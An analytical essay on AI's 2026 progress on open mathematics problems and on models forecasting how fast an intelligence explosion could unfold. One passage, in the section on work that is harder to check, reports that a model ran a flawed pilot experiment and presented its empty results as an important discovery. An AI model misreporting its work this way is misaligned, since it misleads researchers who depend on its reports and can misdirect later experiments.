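In the October results, AI had a higher success rate on the most important problems than on the full set. If people and AI found the same problems hard, though, AI should do worst on the most important ones, where the most people have failed. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) uses AI models to compare problems in pairs and rank them by importance. Leech and colleagues found that 90 of OpenAI's 372 results concern problems on this list. That is 18% of the list, about twice the success rate for the 4,000 problems as a whole.

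The comparison is rough because importance isn't the same as difficulty, and OpenAI may have put extra computing into the best-known problems. Important problems also have more special cases worth publishing, and ProofAtlas marks 243 of its 500 entries as open with some cases solved. Even so, the figures show little sign that AI is less likely to make progress on famous problems.

Mathematicians' reactions suggest one reason why. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of his, which replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. The trick, and two papers built on it, appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two problems "so different, they could not be farther apart".

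Something similar had happened in May, when an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. Quanta Magazine reports that the model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before.

A person who knows one field well may work for years on a problem whose solution needs an idea from another field. The same problem may be fairly easy for a model trained on the literature of both. Such a problem stays open longer because mathematicians specialise, so people who judge its difficulty by how long it has been open will overestimate it.

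AI can also avoid an obstacle that people had come to regard as the problem. Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions is to determine whether a single method can decide if any given equation has a solution in fractions. The answer for whole numbers has been known to be no since 1970. Leech and colleagues explain that the version for fractions remained open because nobody could define the whole numbers among the fractions with a certain type of formula. OpenAI's model proved that the answer for fractions is also no, without using such a definition.

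If breadth of knowledge accounts for much of AI's success, its recent results could overstate what it will achieve later. Models would first solve the problems whose missing piece already existed somewhere, and fewer of those would remain. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who keeps a list of the problems Erdős posed, had hoped for something like this. He told Quanta Magazine that he wanted to clear away the obscure ones and be left with "a core of interesting, difficult problems". Between January 2024 and August 2025, he and his contributors changed the status of 111 problems from open to solved, partly because they found that mathematicians had solved some of them years before.

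But solutions also create new pieces for other proofs to use. The proof about fractions relies on two other new theorems from the same release, and four other papers in the release cite the release's result on the Riemann hypothesis. Some of the methods also look new, including a code used in the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Moshkovitz called bizarre. The supply of solvable problems could grow or shrink depending on which of these effects is larger, and six months of results are not enough to tell.

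### What more computing did for problems that had resisted

The roughly 3,600 problems without a published result might be much harder than the rest, or they might just need more than three hours. Later events partly show which explanation is right for a few of the most famous problems.

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven math problems. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each one. Understanding AI reports that OpenAI had tried some of them by August without success. The company then solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing for that problem. That is at least a thousand times the average cost of an October result.

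The Riemann hypothesis was proved in stages. It says that certain points, which determine how regularly the primes are spaced, all lie on the centre line of a vertical strip. Before October, mathematicians had excluded such points only from a narrowing sliver at the edges. OpenAI's model excluded them from a quarter of the strip. Tim Santens, one of the mathematicians who wrote to Proofs and Prompts, had considered this result "complete science fiction". It didn't come from OpenAI's standard procedure, so Leech and colleagues infer that it needed far more than three hours. About seven weeks later, Alpöge and Claude proved the full hypothesis.

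These cases show that a failed cheap attempt is weak evidence that a problem is out of reach. In August, someone could reasonably have counted both problems among those AI would never solve. But the cases don't show that more computing usually works. Companies announce expensive successes but have little reason to announce expensive failures, so nobody outside knows how many million-dollar attempts failed. The models also improved between August and November, so it's impossible to separate the effect of extra computing from that of better AI.

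An experiment could separate them. OpenAI could take a random sample of the problems its model failed on and run the same model on them in two ways:

1. **Many separate attempts of three hours each.** If these solve many more problems, luck explains much of the original failure, and the results would move towards the fifth row of the table.
2. **One attempt with the same total computing.** If only this helps, the problems need longer chains of reasoning than three hours allow.

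If neither helped, the problems would probably need an idea that the model is very unlikely to have, though a better model might have it. The difference matters for an intelligence explosion because extra chips are enough to overcome bad luck, but AI would have to become more intelligent to find the missing ideas.

The average over the whole sample could also hide a group of very hard problems, as it did in the experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues. OpenAI would have to publish the number of attempts and the result for each problem to show whether such a group exists.

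Only OpenAI can do this for the October model, because the company hasn't released it. The mathematicians who advise OpenAI on publication had asked AI developers to stop testing advanced problems on closed systems, but OpenAI declined. Anyone can run a smaller version on public models. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a list of open problems, sorted into four levels of importance, whose solutions a program can check. Researchers could therefore repeat the attempts thousands of times without asking mathematicians to read each one, and see whether extra computing helps as much with the most important problems as with the least important.

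### Work that is harder to check

The results so far favour people who expected hard problems to be solved quickly. Nearly a third of the most famous problems in a field were solved in half a year, including one open since 1859. A forecaster extrapolating from the previous three decades would have expected none, or perhaps one, to be solved in that time.

However, mathematics may be the field where AI has the greatest advantage. Its open problems are already stated exactly, most of the relevant knowledge is written down, and the answers don't depend on experiments. Above all, a computer can check a proof once it is translated into a formal language such as Lean. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the October results came with a complete check of this kind. OpenAI withdrew three of the other proofs within days and repaired 14 more.

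Checking proofs is getting faster too. AI agents at Anthropic took 11 days to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in September, and by November they could do it in 30 hours, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

A low success rate is tolerable when attempts are easy to check. A company can attempt 4,000 proofs, have a computer reject nine tenths of them, and still have hundreds of theorems. If an expert needed a day to judge each attempt, checking them all would take one person about 16 years of work, most of it spent on failures.

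A solved problem also isn't always useful. Aaronson knew of no direct practical implications of any of the October results. One is a faster method for the Fourier transform, a calculation engineers use constantly, but the saving is so tiny that he doesn't expect anyone to adopt it soon. He has no doubt that mathematicians could do valuable things with the new ideas if they understood all 372 papers. That would take people a long time, unless they leave it to AI.

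The search for security flaws in software falls between pure mathematics and ordinary work, because a program can often confirm that a flaw is real, but how much the flaw matters depends on how people use the software. *How much has discovery accelerated? (2026)* found that discoveries had sped up, though generally less for the more severe kinds of flaw. Lists of flaws that attackers have used grew much more slowly than lists of all known flaws. So AI also speeds up the search for important flaws, but by less than the total number of discoveries suggests.

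AI has done worse at everyday research work. Epoch AI gave leading models tasks its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standard it applies to its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgement. For instance, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could carry out.

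Epoch tested six newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reports that none of them met the standard on any task. On research tasks, they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious weakness in an AI that has to check its own work.

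GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, no higher than GPT-6 Astra's average in October. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra had set a record on Epoch's index of mathematical ability. Outstanding mathematical ability evidently doesn't guarantee good results on office work that Epoch's staff do every week. This is the reverse of what happened with Hilbert's tenth problem, and another reason not to treat difficulty for people as a measure of difficulty for AI.

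The test is small and covers one organisation. It is also strict, because a task fails if even one mistake would make an editor send it back. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82%, 17 points more than Fable 5.1 had a month earlier, although the two rounds may not be exactly comparable. Epoch has already handed the making of basic charts over to AI and dropped that task from the test. The remaining difficulty looks more like a set of skills that developers find harder to train because nobody can grade them automatically. Nothing here suggests a barrier as hard as the worst cases in complexity theory.

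AI research includes both kinds of work. The results of 2026 give good reason to expect rapid progress on the easily checked kind, such as making a training program run faster. Deciding which experiment to run and what its result means is closer to Epoch's tasks. In one of these, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but allowed them too little text to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the failures as an important discovery about the models' abilities. A proof checker would have caught a comparable mistake in a proof within seconds. In AI research, a mistake like this could misdirect the next round of experiments, and more computing power would speed up those experiments without correcting the mistake.

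## Turning the answers into a forecast of takeoff speed

The returns to research, r, determine whether progress speeds up or slows down once AI has taken over AI research. A forecast of takeoff speed also depends on how much faster research initially becomes, how far software can improve before it reaches a limit, and how quickly one generation of AI can produce the next.

### Stalling, slowing down and staying finite

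Some sceptics predict that an intelligence explosion would stall, others that it would slow down, and others that it would never reach a singularity. The last prediction is compatible with almost any takeoff speed.

Ord gives the example of AI making research ten times as fast, after which the pace never rises again. There would be no singularity, but each year would still bring a decade of ordinary progress, which Ord considers dangerously fast.

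In a stall, further research adds almost nothing, because AI has reached a ceiling or a step that it can neither take nor avoid.

"Slow down" can mean that each doubling of software takes longer than the last, or only that every step takes longer than it otherwise would. The data shortage described in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* would cause the second, milder kind of slowdown.

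A forecast is easier to interpret if it states how much progress will happen in how much time.

### How large a burst could be

Davidson and Houlden (2025) make such a forecast in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They imagine that an AI company replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast, while its stock of chips stays the same. The outcome then depends mainly on the initial speed-up, the distance to the limits of software, and the value of r.

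The initial speed-up is much smaller than the 900-fold increase in thinking, because research also needs experiments and researchers duplicate one another's work. In one of Davidson and Houlden's calculations, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast, and thinking 30 times as fast makes it another 5.5 times as fast, for a combined speed-up of about 15-fold. Estimates based on surveys of AI researchers ran from 10-fold to 28-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a more cautious range of 2-fold to 32-fold, with a central value of 8-fold, partly because weaker AI will already have found some of the easy improvements.

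They use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, with a central value of 1.2. They started from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, raised it to 4 to include kinds of progress that the estimate leaves out, and then cut it to 1.2, mainly because the stock of chips no longer grows and the easy improvements will already have been made. Most of these adjustments are judgements, and a few different judgements could easily have put the central value below 1.

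The distance to the limits is even less certain. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ calculations while a person grows up, and they assume that training the first AI able to do all of AI research will take about 10²⁸. Matching the brain would make training 10,000 times more efficient. They then list ways AI training could improve on the brain, such as using far more data and choosing it better. In total, they estimate that efficiency could rise by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, equal to 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent rate of about tenfold a year.

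Davidson and Houlden drew random combinations from these ranges and counted how often each amount of progress occurred. A "year of progress" means a year of AI progress at the recent rate, counting both better software and more chips.

| Amount of progress | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

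Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, or between ChatGPT and OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to chips, which their model holds fixed, so three years of overall progress requires six years' worth of software progress. They think 30 years of progress in one year would require either a further 30 orders of magnitude of efficiency gains or a completely new kind of AI.

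The percentages depend on the ranges they chose, and they say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers. Adding the time needed to retrain each generation hardly changed the results. When they modelled AI taking over research gradually, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose to 32%, but they also used more favourable values for r and the distance to the limits in that version.

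### Why a large burst can still fizzle out

In the model, r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit, so progress eventually slows, whatever value r starts from.

The next table shows the results of Davidson and Houlden's equations for three starting values of r, with their central values for everything else. It measures progress in software doublings, which happened about four times a year before AI took over the research. The limit is 88 doublings away.

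| r at the start | Doublings in year 1 | Doublings in year 2 | Doublings in year 3 | Overall progress in year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 12 | 3 or 4 | 2 | 1.5 years |
| 1.2 | 35 | 11 | 4 | 4.4 years |
| 2.4 | 82 | 1 | fewer than 1 | 10 years |

In the middle row, software progress starts at eight times the old pace and reaches almost eleven times within five months. By then software has covered a sixth of the distance to its limit, r has fallen to 1, and the pace starts to drop. In the third year it returns to the old pace. AI has still made more than six years' worth of progress at the old pace in three years, though someone who looked only at the third year might conclude that automating research had achieved nothing.

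Most of this burst comes from the initial jump, not from acceleration. If r starts at 1.2 and the initial speed-up is 2, the first year brings about one year of overall progress. If the speed-up is 32, it brings between six and seven years. The size of the initial speed-up therefore matters about as much as whether r is above 1, but the debate about r has drawn attention away from it.

The bottom row does end in a stall, because AI has used up nearly all the improvements that exist. Davidson and Houlden cite two sceptics, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubt that a software explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude. On the same scale, one order of magnitude is about one year of progress, which would be hard to distinguish from the progress an AI company makes in a good year.

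A shortage of chips could also make the burst smaller than the model predicts, because the model assumes that extra thinking can substitute fairly well for missing experiments. The middle row stays well below the 30-fold ceiling that Forethought calculated on a less favourable assumption, but the bottom row depends on far higher speeds.

### How long one turn of the loop takes

At its fastest, the run in the bottom row doubles software quality every five hours. The equations allow this because they treat improvement as continuous, as if AI used every tiny gain the instant it appeared. In reality, somebody has to find an improvement, build it into a system and put that system to work. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time.

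He proves that growth becomes singular, meaning that it reaches infinity at a finite date, only if two conditions hold. If Tₙ is the length of the nth turn and ΔAₙ is the gain in capability A from it, they are:

- the sum of all the Tₙ is finite, so that infinitely many turns fit into a limited time;
- the sum of all the ΔAₙ is infinite, so that the gains eventually pass every level.

A singularity therefore requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough that the total time is finite. If successive generations take 1 month, 1/2 a month, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total grows without limit, and there is no singularity however large the gains are. If each generation takes half as long as the one before, the total is two months, and a fixed gain from each generation is enough for a singularity.

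The result can seem odd, because an AI without a singularity can be far more alarming than one with a singularity. Suppose one AI squares its capability every month, going from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. After six months its capability has passed 10¹⁹, but it never becomes infinite. A second AI gains one point each time it redesigns itself. The first redesign takes a month, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Its capability becomes infinite after two months, yet a day before that it has gained only about six points, and its 53rd redesign would have to take less than a nanosecond.

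Ord thinks it very unlikely that real generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can rewrite its surrounding program in seconds, but designing a better way to train models takes months, and replacing today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades. The quick improvements affect only a small part of the system and would soon run out.

Once turns take time, Ord considers the default to be growth that is faster than exponential but not singular. He gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next, then 30%. If this pattern continued, the measure would rise about 80-million-fold in two years and still be finite at every later date.

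He suggests that an explosion might go through several phases. Growth is exponential at first, at the speed of human research. It becomes faster than exponential while AI shortens the generation time. Once the generation time can't fall any further, growth is exponential again, now at machine speed, until it levels off near a ceiling.

If a minimum generation time kept software from doubling more than once a week, the run in the earlier calculation that starts with r at 2.4 would produce about 50 doublings in its first year instead of 82. That is just over six years of progress instead of ten. So a limit that rules out a singularity might reduce the practical size of the burst by only a third or so. Ord proposes that regulators require the leading companies to report their generation times, which would help forecasters more than another estimate of r from old data.

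### Thorstad's case against sustained explosive growth

The philosopher David Thorstad objects to the "singularity hypothesis", on which AI's general intelligence keeps growing at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above the human level. This is a stronger claim than Davidson and Houlden's. He thinks such an unusual claim needs unusually good evidence, and that people should give it a very low probability until they have it.

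Some of his reasons for doubt are familiar, such as ideas getting harder to find and bottlenecks holding up the whole process. He adds that growth runs into physical limits. Chipmakers already use transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a new factory costs billions of dollars.

He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. Leading chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but hardly anyone would say computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because chess and Go ratings are logarithmic and none of the results measures how much AI research a better AI could do.

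Thorstad is more convincing when he examines the opposing arguments. Chalmers had suggested that a small difference in design ability can make a huge difference to the result, since Alan Turing designed a computer and an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. It can't show that gains will stay large through many rounds of self-improvement.

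Bostrom's equation sets the growth rate of intelligence equal to design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each unit of improvement. To get growth that reaches infinity, he assumes that recalcitrance falls as AI becomes more intelligent. He supports this with Moore's law, taking the effort behind it to be roughly constant. Thorstad points out that this effort rose steeply. That defeats Bostrom's argument but not the case for an explosion, since the same chip data imply an r of about five.

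Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI made a similar reply in the discussion below Harris's *Summary* (2024) of Thorstad's paper. Standard models of economic growth assume strong diminishing returns, yet they predict growth towards infinity if AI can do most work and people can turn the extra output into more AI. Thorstad answered that he had never called diminishing returns decisive, but had listed them as one of several reasons for doubt and asked for a strong argument on the other side. He also said his paper was about a technological singularity, not an economic one.

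Part of the disagreement is about what "singularity" should mean. In the same discussion, Cotton-Barratt proposed using the word if the economy grows more than tenfold in a decade. That requires growth of about 26% a year, which would be astonishing but need not accelerate. Another commenter asked what evidence, short of the event itself, would satisfy Thorstad. The question is fair, because anyone who waits for decisive proof of a fast takeoff may get it only when the takeoff is under way.

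Thorstad's case is strong against the singularity hypothesis but much weaker against a burst of several years' worth of progress. In the central run of Davidson and Houlden's model, acceleration lasts less than five months, so Thorstad could accept that run and still reject the singularity hypothesis.

### Patel's answers to objections

Dwarkesh Patel makes the kind of argument Thorstad asked for, but bases it on recent events rather than theory. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within a couple of months. (Salvaggio's summary gave only the shorter time.) He then expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, perhaps as early as 2027.

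His main reason is that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI already excels at. AI companies mostly want to know whether a method works, so working through thousands of possible methods would be very valuable to them, whereas solving a long list of conjectures doesn't necessarily help mathematicians, who want to understand why things are true. Patel mentions an AI researcher, Sholto Douglas, who thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier by combining known ideas.

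Patel answered his critics eleven days later in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). One reader, who used AI every day at work, said it was nowhere near as capable as Patel implied. Patel agreed that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, but argued that narrow skill at AI research is enough, because better research produces AI that is better in general. GPT-6 can't edit his videos, for example, but it does nearly everything better than GPT-3 did. He expects automated research to make as much progress in one year as was made between those two models.

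That would be about six years of progress in one year. Based on Davidson and Houlden's results, the chance of this is somewhere between 20% and 60%, though they assume that the number of chips stays fixed and Patel doesn't.

Another critic, Cindy Wu, objected that AI can improve only on what somebody can measure, and that turning vague goals into good measures is most of the work. Patel replied that researchers already have several hard measures of general progress, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether it could work out general relativity from texts written before 1700.

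These measures would be hard to fake, but they don't fully answer Wu. A model can predict text extremely well and still be poor at choosing a research project or recognising its own bad work, the weaknesses Epoch AI found in its tests. AI research could speed up on every measure in Patel's list while those abilities lag far behind.

Wu also thought that Patel had overlooked the work of producing training data. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, had compared public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. Most of the gains in data came from filtering text and generating artificial text, which AI researchers can do without knowing much about any other field. This is useful evidence that AI could take over the work. But the comparison covers only public data and the first phase of training,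 and Forethought's account of data gives human expertise a much larger role.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expects much less from automation. He predicts that even if AI could do every well-defined task in most cognitive jobs, there would be no sudden break. People would still do the essential but hard-to-specify work that connects those tasks, and this would limit the overall speed. He points to software companies where AI now writes nearly all the code. They release products somewhat faster, but he sees no clear benefit to users yet. METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast counts against the view that automation does little, but it is consistent with his prediction of no sudden break.

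Experts who agree about most of the facts still give different odds. For *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Patel interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, who led *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would take AI past every human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Both thought even 20% was high enough to require a plan.

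### Four scenarios for the problems outside AI research

How many of the world's problems AI solves depends on how much they vary in difficulty and on how strong the self-improvement loop is.

The table combines the strength of the loop with the spread of difficulty, for the field with 100 open problems and 50 years of past research at today's rate. AI makes research in the field 100 times as fast as today with a weak loop and a million times as fast with a strong one. Both figures are invented, and they describe effective research effort, after any loss to duplication and shortages. A wide spread of difficulty covers 12 orders of magnitude and a narrow one covers four.

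| Scenario | Solved within ten years | Still open | How sudden the change is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak loop, wide spread | 11% | 89% | Gradual, with 4% solved in the first year |
| Weak loop, narrow spread | 33% | 67% | Fast but visible in advance, with 12% solved in the first year |
| Strong loop, wide spread | 44% | 56% | Very sudden, with 36% solved in the first year and 8% in the next nine |
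| Strong loop, narrow spread | 100% | none | Over within six months |

The spread covers only problems outside AI research, because the difficulty of problems within AI research already helps determine whether the loop is strong or weak.

If the loop is weak and the spread is wide, the hard-problems objection is nearly all correct. AI improves quickly for about a year, then its progress slows, and most scientific questions are still open a decade later. Even so, the field solves about 17 times as many problems as it would have in ten ordinary years.

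A weak loop with a narrow spread might change people's lives more than a strong loop with a wide spread, if the problems that matter most to them are moderately hard. Solving a third of the open problems in medicine and energy would mean an enormous number of solutions. Governments and companies would also have years to adapt, since the solutions would arrive over the whole decade.

Observers are most likely to be confused by a strong loop with a wide spread. The intelligence explosion would happen exactly as its supporters predicted, with AI going far beyond human ability within months. But by the fifth year, critics could correctly point out that even a superhuman AI had failed to solve most problems.

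Machines would take care of all the problems of science, as Good hoped, only if the loop were strong and the spread narrow. Any questions left after six months would then be new ones that the answers had raised.

Every row leaves out slow physical steps such as drug trials, so the solutions in the last row might exist as designs within six months but take a decade to reach the people who need them. Different fields could also end up in different rows. The results of 2026 suggest that famous problems in mathematics have a fairly narrow spread of difficulty, but they provide little evidence about problems in biology or engineering.

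### Transforming the world without an explosion

The economist Noah Smith writes in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears is about whether an intelligence explosion is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent it. He has come to think this may be the wrong way to frame the subject.

AI could transform the world without an intelligence explosion. Progress at a constant rate still adds up, and would do so very quickly if AI had raised that rate tenfold. Companies also take years to make full use of a new technology, so existing AI would go on changing how people work even if nobody built a better model. And someone who wanted to cause serious harm could do so with an AI that can't improve itself.

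Conversely, very capable AI may change daily life slowly. According to an earlier post on Smith's blog, Noahpinion, most people now use AI every day but still drive to work, sit in front of a computer and collect a paycheck much as before. Forecasting when ordinary life will change therefore requires a separate estimate of how fast people put AI to use.

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) recommends separating the direction of change from its speed and scale. He writes that people who expect superintelligence soon often think AI could fit a century of technological progress into a decade. This view and the hard-problems objection can both be true, although they sound like opposites.

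Suppose research effort would normally grow by 2% a year. Over a century, the total amount of research ever done in a field would rise about sevenfold. If AI made research 100 times as fast as today, the field would reach the same total in just over three years. That century's worth of progress would solve about 7% of the open problems with a wide spread of difficulty, or just over a fifth with a narrow spread, and the hardest problems would remain unsolved in both cases.
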